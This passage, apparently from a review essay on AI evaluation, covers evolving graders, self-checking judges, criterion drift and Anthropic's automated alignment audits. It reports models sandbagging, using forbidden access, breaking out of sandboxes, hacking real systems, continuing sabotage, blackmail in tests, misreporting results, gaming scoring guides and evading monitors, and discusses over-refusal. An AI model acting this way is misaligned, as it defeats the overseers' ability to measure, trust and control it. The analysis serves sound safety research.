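Coding has executable tests, so an evolving reviewer can only add to them. An experiment on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, compared the evolving search with one that kept its evaluation fixed. On the 28 tasks that neither search had used, the coder from the evolving search passed 82.1% and the other coder passed 75.0%, a difference of only two tasks. On Polyglot, an easier coding benchmark, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9% of 166 tasks, a difference of three, although the evolving search reached its result at a lower cost.

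Better judgment by the reviewers probably did not cause the gain on DeepSWE. The first six reviewers that the search promoted accepted between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed the tests, so their verdicts carried almost no information. The last reviewer was much stricter, accepting 21% of the failing patches but also only 35% of the correct ones, and it took over after the search had already produced its winning coder. More likely, work on the reviewer improved code that the coder also used, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected shared parts of the system.

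The evidence from paper writing is stronger. Four model reviewers judged 100 papers from each writer. On average, they accepted 21.8% of the papers by the writer from the fixed search and 38.8% of those by the writer from the evolving search. The two searches cost about the same. One reviewer also came from the evolving search, but the advantage does not depend on it, since the averages without that reviewer are 25.7% and 42.0%.

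The result may still depend on what the reviewers have in common. All four reviewers and the writers ran on GPT-5.5, and judges built on the same model can share errors. The reviewers' standards also differed widely, with one accepting 2% of the evolved writer's papers and another accepting 81%. No human expert read the papers, so the result shows only that model reviewers preferred the evolved writer's work.

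The researchers also used the changing criterion to correct a bias toward AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted these papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Each time a new reviewer took over in the evolving search, the AI-written papers its predecessor had accepted became examples to reject. Rejecting these examples counted for a quarter of a later reviewer's score, and accuracy on human papers made up the rest. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of AI-written ones. It agreed with human decisions 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed search.

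Equal acceptance rates are correct only if the two groups of papers deserve acceptance equally often, and nobody checked whether they do. The method treats every AI-written paper in the pool as if a reviewer should reject it, whatever its quality. That may be a reasonable way to make a lenient reviewer stricter, but the added strictness comes from the designers' assumption rather than human judgments of those papers.

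### A metric grown from ten examples

Collecting hundreds of human labels is expensive, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, tried to manage with very few. Their metric combines small detectors, each designed to find one kind of defect. An evolutionary search creates, revises and discards combinations, favoring those that agree with ten reference items. It also takes into account how much the detectors agree on unlabeled outputs. A further set of reference items, withheld from the search, is used to audit the metric. People can inspect the detectors more easily than a single model judge that returns a number.

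Ten items constrain such a search only weakly. If each item has a yes-or-no verdict, a metric that guesses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten, so a search through several thousand combinations could find a few that match by luck. Even without a search, a single metric that is wrong on 26% of cases has a 5% chance of matching all ten. The unread items are meant to reveal whether a metric fits only the items it was trained on.

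The full system, Double Ratchet, improves the metric together with an agent's skills, which are reusable procedures that the agent writes for itself. Zhang and colleagues tested it on code generation, database queries and report writing. On held-out tasks, it achieved between 88% and 110% of the gain that the same agent made when guided by correct answers or, where none existed, by the best available scoring guide. That is impressive for ten examples, although an agent may need only a rough metric to find the larger improvements.

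The reference items were essential. When the researchers removed the safeguards that tied the metric to them, it collapsed into a detector with no useful content, which did not happen when they removed the procedure for revising and retiring detectors. In the report-writing task, the agent also developed skills that exploited the scoring guide. It took an independent judge, in a human-designed audit outside the loop, to find this failure. The researchers report that adding one detector fixed it. A judge that knew the task then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs for which it had a preference.

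A weak metric can also do harm without any visible failure. *The Blind Curator* (2026) studies agents that drop a skill after seeing it fail. If a biased judge misses the failures, the agent keeps its bad skills, and its reported scores don't show the problem.

*DecoEvo* (2026) uses a different kind of fixed point, two frozen auditors that examine scoring guides written by another part of the system. One auditor uses the public task description to find requirements that a guide omits. The other looks for answers that differ in quality but get nearly the same score under the guide. A new version of the guide-writer replaces the old one only if, on held-out cases, it does better on at least one audit and not materially worse on the other. This rule prevents a large gain on one audit from hiding a material loss on the other, but the result can be no better than the frozen auditors.

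### A judge that learns from a copy of itself

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) removed human labels from the training reward. It trained a judge, a model that reads an answer and a list of criteria, explains its reasoning and gives a yes or no for each criterion. A checker then reads the judge's reasoning and scores it from 0 to 4. The checker is a copy of the judge, updated to the judge's current weights after every training step. The judge makes eight attempts at each case, and training favors the ones the checker scores higher than the rest. The idea is that judging an answer and checking a judgment use the same skill, so progress in one should help the other.

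At first the checker also answered yes or no to each criterion, and this created a shortcut. Training that made the judge say "yes" more often made its copy say "yes" more often too, which raised the reward. Between steps 10 and 100 the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70, while the judge's accuracy stayed at 73%. When the checker gave a single number instead, the reward rose from 0.48 to 0.66 and accuracy rose from 72% to 79%. Changing the format closed this shortcut, though Liu and colleagues do not claim that it closes all of them.

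Training still has to stop at some point. For this Liu and colleagues use 100 prompts on which people have verified the correct verdicts. If *A* is the judge's accuracy on these and *e* is the checker's average error as a fraction of the four-point scale, the stopping index is

*V* = [*A* + 2(1 − *e*)] / 3.

The checker's error counts twice because training depends on differences between scores, and the difference between two scores can be off by the sum of their errors. The rule keeps the version with the highest *V*, which for a 9-billion-parameter model came at step 130. The next table compares that version with the start and end of training, where the values of *V* follow from the other figures.

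| | Start | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on the 100 prompts | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Checker gives exactly the right score | 21.5% | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Checker's average error, in points out of 4 | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| Stopping index *V* | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Judge's accuracy on HealthBench, a separate medical test | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |

After step 130, the judge's accuracy on the 100 prompts kept rising, but the checker got worse. It gave 3 or 4 points to mediocre reasoning and sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score. The judge also lost most of its gains on the medical test. A developer who watched only accuracy on the 100 prompts would have kept training past the best version.

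The decline was much smaller in the two other models that Liu and colleagues trained, so the late collapse may not be typical. The case for using a copy as the checker is also less clear than they suggest. A checker frozen at the start did far worse, leaving the judge at 62.7% on the 100 prompts, but the judge reached 73.1% with a larger, unchanging model from outside the loop. With that larger checker, the judge did worse on HealthBench and slightly better on two other tests. The method also needed human labels to decide when to stop, although they never entered the reward.

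### When the score rises because the grader has changed

When the reward rises late in RECURSE training, the judge may have improved, or the checker may only have become more lenient. The second possibility is criterion drift, and Pu and colleagues raise the same concern about any system that can revise its own evaluation criteria.

When a developer replaces the grader along with the system, the score can rise even though the answers get worse. In an invented example, version 1 of a system gives good answers 60% of the time, and the old grader accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, so 58% of all answers pass. Version 2 gives good answers only 50% of the time, but the new grader accepts 90% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, so 70% pass.

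| | Version 1 (60% good) | Version 2 (50% good) |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 58% | 50% |
| New grader | 74% | 70% |

If a progress report used the current grader each time, the score would rise from 58% for version 1 to 70% for version 2, even though the system had become worse.

The remedy is to keep frozen copies of both systems and both graders and fill in the whole table. Here each row shows a decline, so the apparent gain came from the grader. The rows disagree about the size of the decline because a lenient grader also blurs differences. If a grader accepts a share *T* of good answers and a share *F* of bad ones, and a share *g* of the answers are good, the score is

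*F* + (*T* − *F*)*g*.

The difference between two systems' scores is therefore their true difference multiplied by *T* − *F*. This factor is 0.8 for the old grader and 0.4 for the new one, so a true decline of 10 points appears as 8 points in the first row and 4 in the second.

Rescoring needs fresh measurements in every cell, because an old score may have been lucky. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives an example from a search that repeatedly edits the software around a model. In three rounds, the accepted versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the search chose them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when they were measured again. Neither the system nor the evaluator had changed. The search had kept the better of two noisy measurements, which tends to be the one that benefited more from luck.

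The Red Queen Gödel Machine applies half of this remedy. Its new evaluator regrades old work, so the search never mixes scores from two criteria, but the old evaluator does not score new work. Its developers therefore compare writers and provers from different epochs only afterwards, using a fixed panel of judges.

Even a complete table cannot reveal an error that both graders make. Suppose version 3 gives good answers 60% of the time, the same as version 1, but half of its bad answers contain a persuasive mistake that both graders always accept. It would score 76% and 84%, well above version 1 in both rows. Rescoring also cannot settle which grader is right when one ranks version 1 higher and the other ranks version 2 higher. Settling that requires an outside reference, such as human labels for a sample of the disputed answers.

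### The same proofs under three graders

The proof-writing experiment in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* ends in this kind of disagreement. The evolved prover and a prover with a hand-designed procedure each attempted 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three model graders marked every proof from 0 to 7. One had evolved in the same search as the evolved prover. The other two were the existing ProofAutoGrader and the best grader from a search with fixed evaluation.

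| | Evolved prover | Human-engineered prover |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade from all three graders | 4.33 | 4.07 |
| Average grade without the evolved grader | 4.03 | 4.08 |
| Full marks from the evolved grader | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Full marks from ProofAutoGrader | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Full marks from the fixed search's grader | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The evolved prover leads only when its own grader is on the panel. The averages imply that this grader gave it about 4.9 points per proof, nearly a point more than the other two gave. All three graders almost agree on the human-engineered prover's work. With 20 problems and a standard error of about 0.4 points, neither average can establish which prover is better, but the evolved grader's higher scores for its own partner are hard to overlook.

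The evolved grader may have recognized good proofs that the other two marked down. It matched human grades better than they did on a separate set of proofs, and the search had taught it to give credit for terse but correct arguments. But none of those human-graded proofs came from this prover. The search had selected the prover for getting full marks from graders that evolved beside it, so one would expect those graders' mistakes to be concentrated in its proofs.

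The evolving search compares more favorably with the search that kept its evaluator fixed. Without the evolved grader on the panel, the evolved prover averaged 4.03 and the fixed search's prover 3.60, but the evolving search used about four times as much computation to reach that result. When the evolving search had used an amount of computation closer to the fixed search's, the best provers from the two searches tied at 3.73 on the full panel. The developers say the fixed search had stopped improving by then, in which case the extra computation would not have helped it.

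## The view that a model may help test itself if other evidence checks it

A company releasing a model needs to know how it behaves in hundreds of kinds of situation. In most of these, a program can't score the behavior automatically, and there is no collection of human verdicts against which to test an AI judge. Anthropic therefore lets its models do much of the testing and looks for other evidence that could show the tests are wrong. It monitors the model's real work inside the company, collects reports from staff, examines the model's internal activity and gives outside testers access before release.

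One reason to use a model this way is that there can be too much material for people to read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. At ten minutes each, 300,000 transcripts would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. Claude Opus 4.6 summarized the transcripts and rated how concerning each summary was, and researchers followed up. They found that Mythos Preview occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that let it shortcut its task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes, so someone who read only a few hundred transcripts would probably have seen no cases.

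Anthropic also allowed only 24 hours for testing before it let staff use an early version of Mythos Preview as an agent on the company's own systems, and it ran about a dozen kinds of assessment in parallel. Some tests are also hard for people to build. A convincing test of a coding agent needs users, files and tool results that stay consistent with each other over a long session. Anthropic found Mythos Preview far better than earlier models at creating realistic situations that drew out bad behavior.

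### Anthropic's automated behavioral audit

A model fills each of the audit's three roles: the target, which is being tested, the investigator, and the judge. The investigator receives a description of a scenario and probes how the target behaves in it. It can write the target's instructions, play the user, invent tools and their results, and insert words the target supposedly said earlier. It can also rewind a conversation and try something else, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. The judge then reviews the session and scores the target's behavior.

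For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used about 1,150 scenario descriptions, which people had largely written by hand. They include attempts at misuse, high- and low-stakes chances to misbehave, and routine work for simulated users. Two investigators pursued each description, for about 2,300 sessions in total. Anthropic lists 41 dimensions of alignment on which the judge scored the sessions. Most are kinds of misconduct, such as fraud, deceiving users or ignoring explicit constraints. Others are good qualities, such as warmth, or obstacles to testing, such as reasoning that people cannot follow.

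| Part of the instrument | What people supply | What models supply |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The list of dimensions | The decision whether a particular act fits a dimension |
| Items | Most of the scenario descriptions | The simulated users, documents and tool results that the target sees |
| Grading | Checks of selected transcripts | All the scores |
| Summary and decision | The system card and the decision to release | In some recent documents, a review of the assessment |

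People therefore choose what to look for and roughly where to look, while models determine the inputs the target receives and rate how bad its response was.

In some sessions, the investigator has to invent less. The target gets real tools on an isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code, or continues real sessions in which earlier models behaved recklessly. Anthropic points out that the continued sessions come from Opus 4.6 and early versions of Mythos Preview, so a new model that was just as reckless in other situations would look better than it is. Anthropic doubts that the effect was large, since the results varied little with which model had supplied the sessions. But that comparison provides little evidence about situations in which neither model had failed.

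The number of sessions limits the audit too. If a model misbehaved in one ordinary session out of 10,000, a random sample of 2,300 would have only about a one-in-five chance of containing a case. That rate is realistic, since Anthropic monitored internal use and found attempts to circumvent restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. The audit improves the odds by choosing situations likely to provoke misconduct, but this works only for the kinds of misconduct that a person or model has tried to provoke.

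Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic always gave the investigator's role to an earlier model, to reduce the risk of a model grading its own output favorably. This time it ran the audit twice, once using a reduced-safeguards version of Opus 4.6 as both investigator and judge, and once using Mythos Preview in both roles. The published scores are averages of the two runs. Anthropic saw no sign that the model favored itself, because there was no dimension on which Mythos Preview did significantly worse than an earlier model under one investigator and significantly better under the other. That check would catch only a bias large enough to turn a clear loss into a clear win, so a judge that scored itself half a point too high could easily pass. But Mythos Preview was the better investigator, so without it the audit would have been more constrained by Opus 4.6's limitations and probably easier to pass.

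Outsiders cannot repeat this audit because Anthropic keeps most of the scenarios private so that they don't leak into training data. They can use Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for similar tests, which has a smaller set of public scenarios and works with models from many developers. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used Petri 2.0, which simulates all the users and tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 acted as investigators, and three models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored every transcript. Across 362 investigations per model, an early version of Mythos Preview scored at or near the top on safety. It also wrote more often than other developers' models that it might be in a test.

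### A model that repaired its own test software

In the audit, people at least build the framework within which the models work, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, helped with its own testing framework as well. Under the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 discloses that staff used the model extensively, through the company's coding tool Claude Code, to debug its own evaluation software, analyze results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could use such work to influence how its abilities are measured.

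An ordinary repair to the testing software can change a finding. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, succeeds at 40, fails at 40 and crashes on 20. If the software counts crashes as failures, the success rate is 40%. If a repair makes it discard crashed runs as equipment faults, the rate is 50%. Either rule can be reasonable, depending on why the runs crashed, but if the danger threshold were 45%, the choice of rule would determine whether the agent exceeded it. A tired engineer might approve the repair without noticing this effect.

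Anthropic thinks the risk was small because it believes its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

The second reason depends partly on whether the model can be trusted, which is the question being tested. Evidence that passed through software the model had repaired, or through the model's analysis of the results, is weaker if the model has dangerous goals, which is the case that matters. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there was a 5% chance beforehand that the model had dangerous goals, and that sound evaluations would reveal them 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. Finding nothing would lower the chance to about 1%. But if a model with such goals had a 50% chance of hiding the evidence by altering the software, finding nothing would lower it only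 to about 3%. If the model could always hide the evidence, the chance would remain at 5%.

How far this applies to Opus 4.6 depends on which evaluations it repaired, and the passage does not identify them. Anthropic also had evidence that presumably did not depend on that software, such as experience from pilot use and tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body) and the firm Apollo Research. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark thresholds for automating a junior researcher's job, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions, including a survey of 16 employees, to conclude that the model could not do the job. Altered benchmark software is very unlikely to have produced that conclusion.

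The first reason, confidence in the training methods, does not depend on the repairs to Opus 4.6's tests. But it comes in part from earlier models that seemed safe, and Anthropic judged those models partly with the same sort of automated tests. If the tests have always missed a kind of dangerous goal, the results would have been just as reassuring for models that had it.

Neither reason deals with innocent mistakes. A model with no hidden goals can mistake a correctly recorded failure for a bug and "fix" the software so the failure disappears. Anthropic raises a similar concern when it warns that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. Its internal Alignment Stress Testing team reviews and criticizes the capability findings before the company decides on safeguards. This review can catch a weak argument, but a reviewer who starts from the scores would not notice a flaw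 in the software that produced them. To find such a flaw, someone would have to run the old and repaired versions on the same saved outputs and examine every result that changed.

### Testing the judge and the investigator

Because Claude models do so much of the grading, Anthropic tests whether they favor Claude models. It gives the judge transcripts of an agent working on a task, and in some of them the agent does something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Anthropic tells the judge that either Claude or another leading model produced the transcript, and the judge scores how safely the agent behaved. Anthropic then measures whether the judge is more lenient when told that the agent was Claude.

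Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, showed measurable favoritism, especially after a reminder that it was Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored the transcripts with Claude's name less than 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale. For an early version of Mythos Preview, the difference was under 0.1 points and could have been due to chance.

This is good evidence that the label hardly affects the newer judges, but it doesn't show whether they share the faults of the models they grade. If Claude models tended to treat deleting a failing test as acceptable, a Claude judge would be lenient about the deletion whichever model was named on the transcript, and the measured favoritism would be zero. The experiment also deliberately does not test whether a judge recognizes its own style, since all the transcripts came from a smaller model that was not among the judges.

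People tend to check a judge's work on the cases it flags. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, in 1,000 transcripts from tests for dangerous capabilities. A researcher then read the roughly 20 cases that scored above a low cutoff. Most were harmless or involved some other problem, such as refusing a task after completing it. In one, Mythos Preview had used access it was not supposed to use to find the correct answers, and then submitted a somewhat worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious". The low cutoff made the judge less likely to miss such a case, but the researcher could not learn how many it missed by reading only the flagged ones.

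One way to check tests that a model helped write is to run them on models with planted faults. Gupta and colleagues did this for Bloom, Anthropic's tool for generating tests of a chosen behavior, by instructing versions of Claude to show ten peculiar behaviors. Bloom's scores distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of them. For the tenth, self-promotion, a manual check showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. The trial supports Bloom as a measure of behaviors that somebody has already described. Auditing for unknown dangers is harder, because the investigator does not know what to look for, and a fault from training may be subtler than one from an instruction.

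In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic concludes from experience with adversarially designed training that a severe and pervasive hidden fault is "somewhat unlikely" in its models. From the alignment assessment, which includes the audit, it draws the stronger conclusion that such a fault is "unlikely". It is surprising that the assessment supports the stronger conclusion, since deliberate attempts to produce a bad model are among the few ways to learn whether the assessment would detect one.

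Real incidents can also serve as known cases. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed them only while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR.

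Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan picked out. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. No team of people could have read that much, so this is a fair example of what model reviewers make possible. It also shows their limits, because the earlier search had left out transcripts it should have included, and a person discovered the omission while assembling files for someone else. Four recovered incidents are too few to estimate how many the larger review would miss.

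### Choosing the version that passes

Developers save versions of a model, called snapshots, at many points during training. They can test snapshots as training proceeds and use the results to decide what to change. Critics of the system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, objected that this makes the final result hard to interpret, because if a company keeps adjusting and testing until a snapshot passes, the one it releases is certain to have passed.

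An unsafe model could then pass in at least two ways. It might behave well in the kinds of situation the tests contain and badly elsewhere, or it might recognize the tests and behave well in order to be released. A critic can ask of each reassuring result whether a deceptive model would have produced the same one.

Selection could have this effect even if nobody trained the model on the test. Suppose that a bad snapshot has a 10% chance of passing. If ten bad snapshots had independent results, the chance that at least one would pass is 65%. Snapshots of one model resemble each other, so the actual chance is lower. But developers also change the training in response to test results, which can raise the chance of passing whether or not it fixes the underlying fault.

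A researcher who worked on the Opus 4 assessment replied that it had relied mostly on searches for bad behavior, which adapt to each model, and much less on a fixed set of questions. The team had found some behaviors this way, notably blackmail in fictional scenarios, and had reported them without training specifically against them. Nobody understood why the model resorted to blackmail, and training on similar scenarios seemed too narrow a fix. The researcher added that the team had not worked very hard to make the model pass.

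That is a good answer for Opus 4 but a weaker general defense because, as the researcher conceded, a company could also keep adjusting a model until the company's best searches found nothing. Despite its name, Anthropic's automated audit is a development signal wherever its scores guide training. The critics suggested reserving some tests only for the final snapshot, but these would become less useful, like any sealed test, once the company repaired a model that had failed them.

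Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview discusses this danger as contamination or "Goodharting", the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people optimize for it. It also reports an accident of this kind, in which a training error rewarded or penalized some of what Mythos Preview and other recent models wrote in their private reasoning. Monitors read that reasoning to detect bad intentions, so pressure to make it look acceptable could weaken a check that was meant to be separate from training.

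The researcher also replied that the case for releasing Opus 4 rested mainly on the claim that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe or keep up a deception, not on its good behavior. Selecting among snapshots can weaken a claim about incapacity less than a claim about good character, provided that the model is not sandbagging. But a claim about incapacity goes out of date sooner, because abilities grow. In one set of tests, Mythos Preview had to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. It succeeded 4–5% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model could not do complex covert work reliably, but was only moderately confident that it could not keep a secret through an alignment assessment.

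### When other evidence contradicted the audit

This approach depends on whether the other evidence can overturn a good result. With Mythos Preview, it did so early. The 24-hour review found no evidence of coherent dangerous goals, and Anthropic let staff use the model. The most concerning behaviors then appeared during monitored internal use. Anthropic later attributed this to several limits of the review. The investigator had trouble simulating very long sessions, many of the worst behaviors were rare, and a small test group could not reproduce the variety of real work.

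Monitoring therefore corrected the audit, but only after the model had begun working on the company's systems. That delay may be acceptable when the worst incidents are ineffective attempts to get around a restriction. Relying on later monitoring would be a poor way to catch a fault that does serious damage the first time it appears.

Outside testers also got less favorable results than the audit, in which Mythos Preview improved on earlier models in nearly every respect. One group gave it transcripts in which an AI agent had already begun to undermine safety research. An early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its output conflicted with its private reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. The test is artificial because the model would first have to start such sabotage itself,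 which it never did in tests without these transcripts. Andon Labs, a company that runs simulated businesses, found an early version of the model unusually ruthless. The model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off to control the competitor's prices. Anthropic called this valuable evidence because its own tests seldom combined several agents with long sessions.

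A more serious conflict arose over Claude Mythos 5. At its launch, Anthropic said the automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behavior, similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. AISI later gave the model a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

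Both results can be correct, because an average over many scenarios hides a fault that is common in only a few of them. If 99 scenarios out of 100 score 1 for misconduct and the last scores 10, the average is 1.09. A reader deciding whether it is safe to give the model a particular job needs the score for situations like that job, and the audit may include few such situations or none.

New models don't always do better on the audit. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this measure, but reported a slight regression for Mythos 5.1. In the same card, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of real incidents, so outside evidence changed the official conclusion as well as the discussion around it.

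### Tests that the model recognizes

Different kinds of evidence check each other less well if one fault affects them all. For example, a model that recognizes a test can get better results in handwritten scenarios, model-written scenarios and outsiders' exercises alike. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and estimated that in about 29% of the audit's transcripts the model considered the possibility of a test, though it did not always mention this in its reasoning.

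The concern has grown with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model that Anthropic released in November 2026 with different safeguards. Anthropic tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox, an enclosed computer environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The two 5.2 models also voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. The fall from 39% may reflect a real improvement, a better ability to recognize tests, or both.

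Anthropic's main method for measuring this recognition itself relies on models. An investigator with tools for reading the target's internal activity examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 whether awareness of a test influenced what the target did. A score of 6 or more means that the judge has connected the awareness to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts and Opus 5.5 in 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how the choices changed, or whether they changed for the better. Without that information, a reader cannot correct the audit's scores. Evidence from a model's internal activity could be a strong check on its visible behavior, but it is less independent when a model interprets the readings.

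A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when a sentence at the start of the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a task chosen because the model cheated on it, so the figures do not give a typical rate of cheating.

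The same tester nearly dismissed a correct warning because they relied on the explanation of the model under test. An automated grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, but the model's account of its work was so convincing that the tester first suspected a bug in the grader. A closer look at the code showed that the grader was right and that the model had misstated the numbers in its solutions.

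Similar doubts apply to monitoring. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks models may understand its oversight better than researchers believe, which would reduce confidence that they cannot exploit the gaps. OpenAI has described a related incident in which models sought information about a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to solve it.

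Anthropic now also publishes Claude's reviews of the company's safety arguments, including one in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 and another in the August *Risk Report*. A model can find a gap in an argument or a number that does not match its source. Its approval is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because a model with something to hide would have a reason to approve.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic presented its risk argument as a list of changes since the last report. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, broadly accepts the result but fears that a company could dismiss each small change in turn and keep an argument long after it had stopped being convincing. Anthropic considers some of its claims weaker than before, including the one that rests on the alignment assessment, but regards its overall conclusion as secure because it had more support than it needed. That reasoning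 is sound if the remaining supports are independent of the one that weakened, but several of them depend on Claude to read the transcripts or on the model not knowing when it is being watched, so they could weaken together.

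## The view that the fault lies in how the capability or danger is defined

Anthropic's behavioral audit scores each session on 41 dimensions, and misconduct that fits none of them gets no score, however carefully the judge reads. Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. If that decision is wrong, keeping the test items secret and grading them accurately will not correct it, as the invented example of ten kinds of situation showed.

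Tests of refusal are a simple case. Suppose a developer defines a safe chatbot as one that refuses harmful requests, and tests it with secret requests and a grader that never errs. A chatbot that refuses all requests, even harmless ones, gets full marks. The developer can detect this flaw only after counting over-refusal as a failure and testing with harmless requests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on benchmarks of both kinds and found that models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal. A developer who tested only refusal would therefore tend to choose more overcautious models.

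Psychologists, who cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, discuss this problem as one of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the thing of interest. One of its examples is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a model's score would not predict its performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. Even if every question is sound and every answer is marked correctly, the claim "this model is good at mathematics" can still be wrong.

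The same thing happens in tests for danger. On several benchmarks, automated attackers find more ways to make a model produce unsafe output than human testers do, faster and at lower cost. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) objects that each of these benchmarks fixes a threat model, meaning the harms, kinds of attack and settings it covers. The standard benchmarks are in English and come from teams in a few countries. An automated attacker may search within their threat models better than any person and still miss a harm that matters only to users elsewhere.

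### How a test can change the idea of what it measures

In *The Evaluation Trap*, Theodore Kalaitzidis of Brown University argues that a framing limits a test and, over time, also changes what researchers mean by the capability being tested.

The argument starts from the assumption of transferability, that success on a test is evidence of the wider capability. Some such assumption is unavoidable because no test covers everything, but it usually goes unstated. A benchmark that rewards answers resembling a target set measures reasoning only if reasoning consists of producing such answers. Someone who rejects that theory of reasoning should not accept the score as a measure of reasoning.

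Developers then choose designs that score well on the benchmark, and they come to describe the capability in terms that the benchmark can measure. Kalaitzidis calls this circularity. The resulting systems are "behaviorally approximate", meaning that they produce the outputs of a capable system under test conditions but lack the mechanism that would produce those outputs elsewhere. When they fail in use, engineers add data or training, which fits the systems more closely to the same definition.

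Circularity differs from Goodhart's law, in which the target stays fixed while the measure drifts away from it. Suppose a laboratory wants a model that does good research and measures this by how many of the model's papers an AI reviewer accepts. Goodhart's law applies if the model learns to please the reviewer while its research stays mediocre. People still know what good research is, so a panel of scientists could expose the gap. The problem becomes circular when the laboratory, and perhaps the field, comes to define "research ability" as writing papers that such reviewers accept. A new test with secret items would then confirm the old result, because its designers would build it from the same definition.

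This is a plausible account of how a field could mislead itself, but *The Evaluation Trap* does not trace any concept changing in this way over time. Its evidence is a detailed reading of one proposal.

### From a claim to a test in four steps

The remedy is to derive the test from the claim before anyone builds a benchmark. The procedure, which Kalaitzidis names Epistematics, has four steps:

1. State the capability as people claim it, in technical papers and in public.
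2. Identify the theories that the claim relies on. A claim that a system "learns", for instance, relies on some account of what learning is.
3. Work out what those theories require of the system's design and of its surroundings.
4. Check whether the proposed test can tell a system with the capability from one that succeeds by a simpler route.

A test fails the last step if a system without the required mechanism can pass it, or if the test cannot single out a system that has the mechanism. The paper names five ways to fail:

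- Proxy substitution: the test measures success at a task, and a system can succeed by exploiting statistical regularities in that task.
- Architectural indistinguishability: some designs cannot contain the mechanism at all, but the test scores only results, so they look the same as designs that can.
- Context blindness: the test never changes the setting, so a skill that works in one setting passes for a general one.
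- Criterion leakage: a system matches a human figure, such as speed of learning, and the match counts as proof that it learns as people do.
- Approximation ceiling: the test stays within the conditions for which developers built the system, and the failures lie outside them.

These types overlap a good deal, since proxy substitution and criterion leakage both involve accepting a result without asking how the system reached it. They are more useful for reminding reviewers what to check than as a classification.

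### The case of autonomous learning

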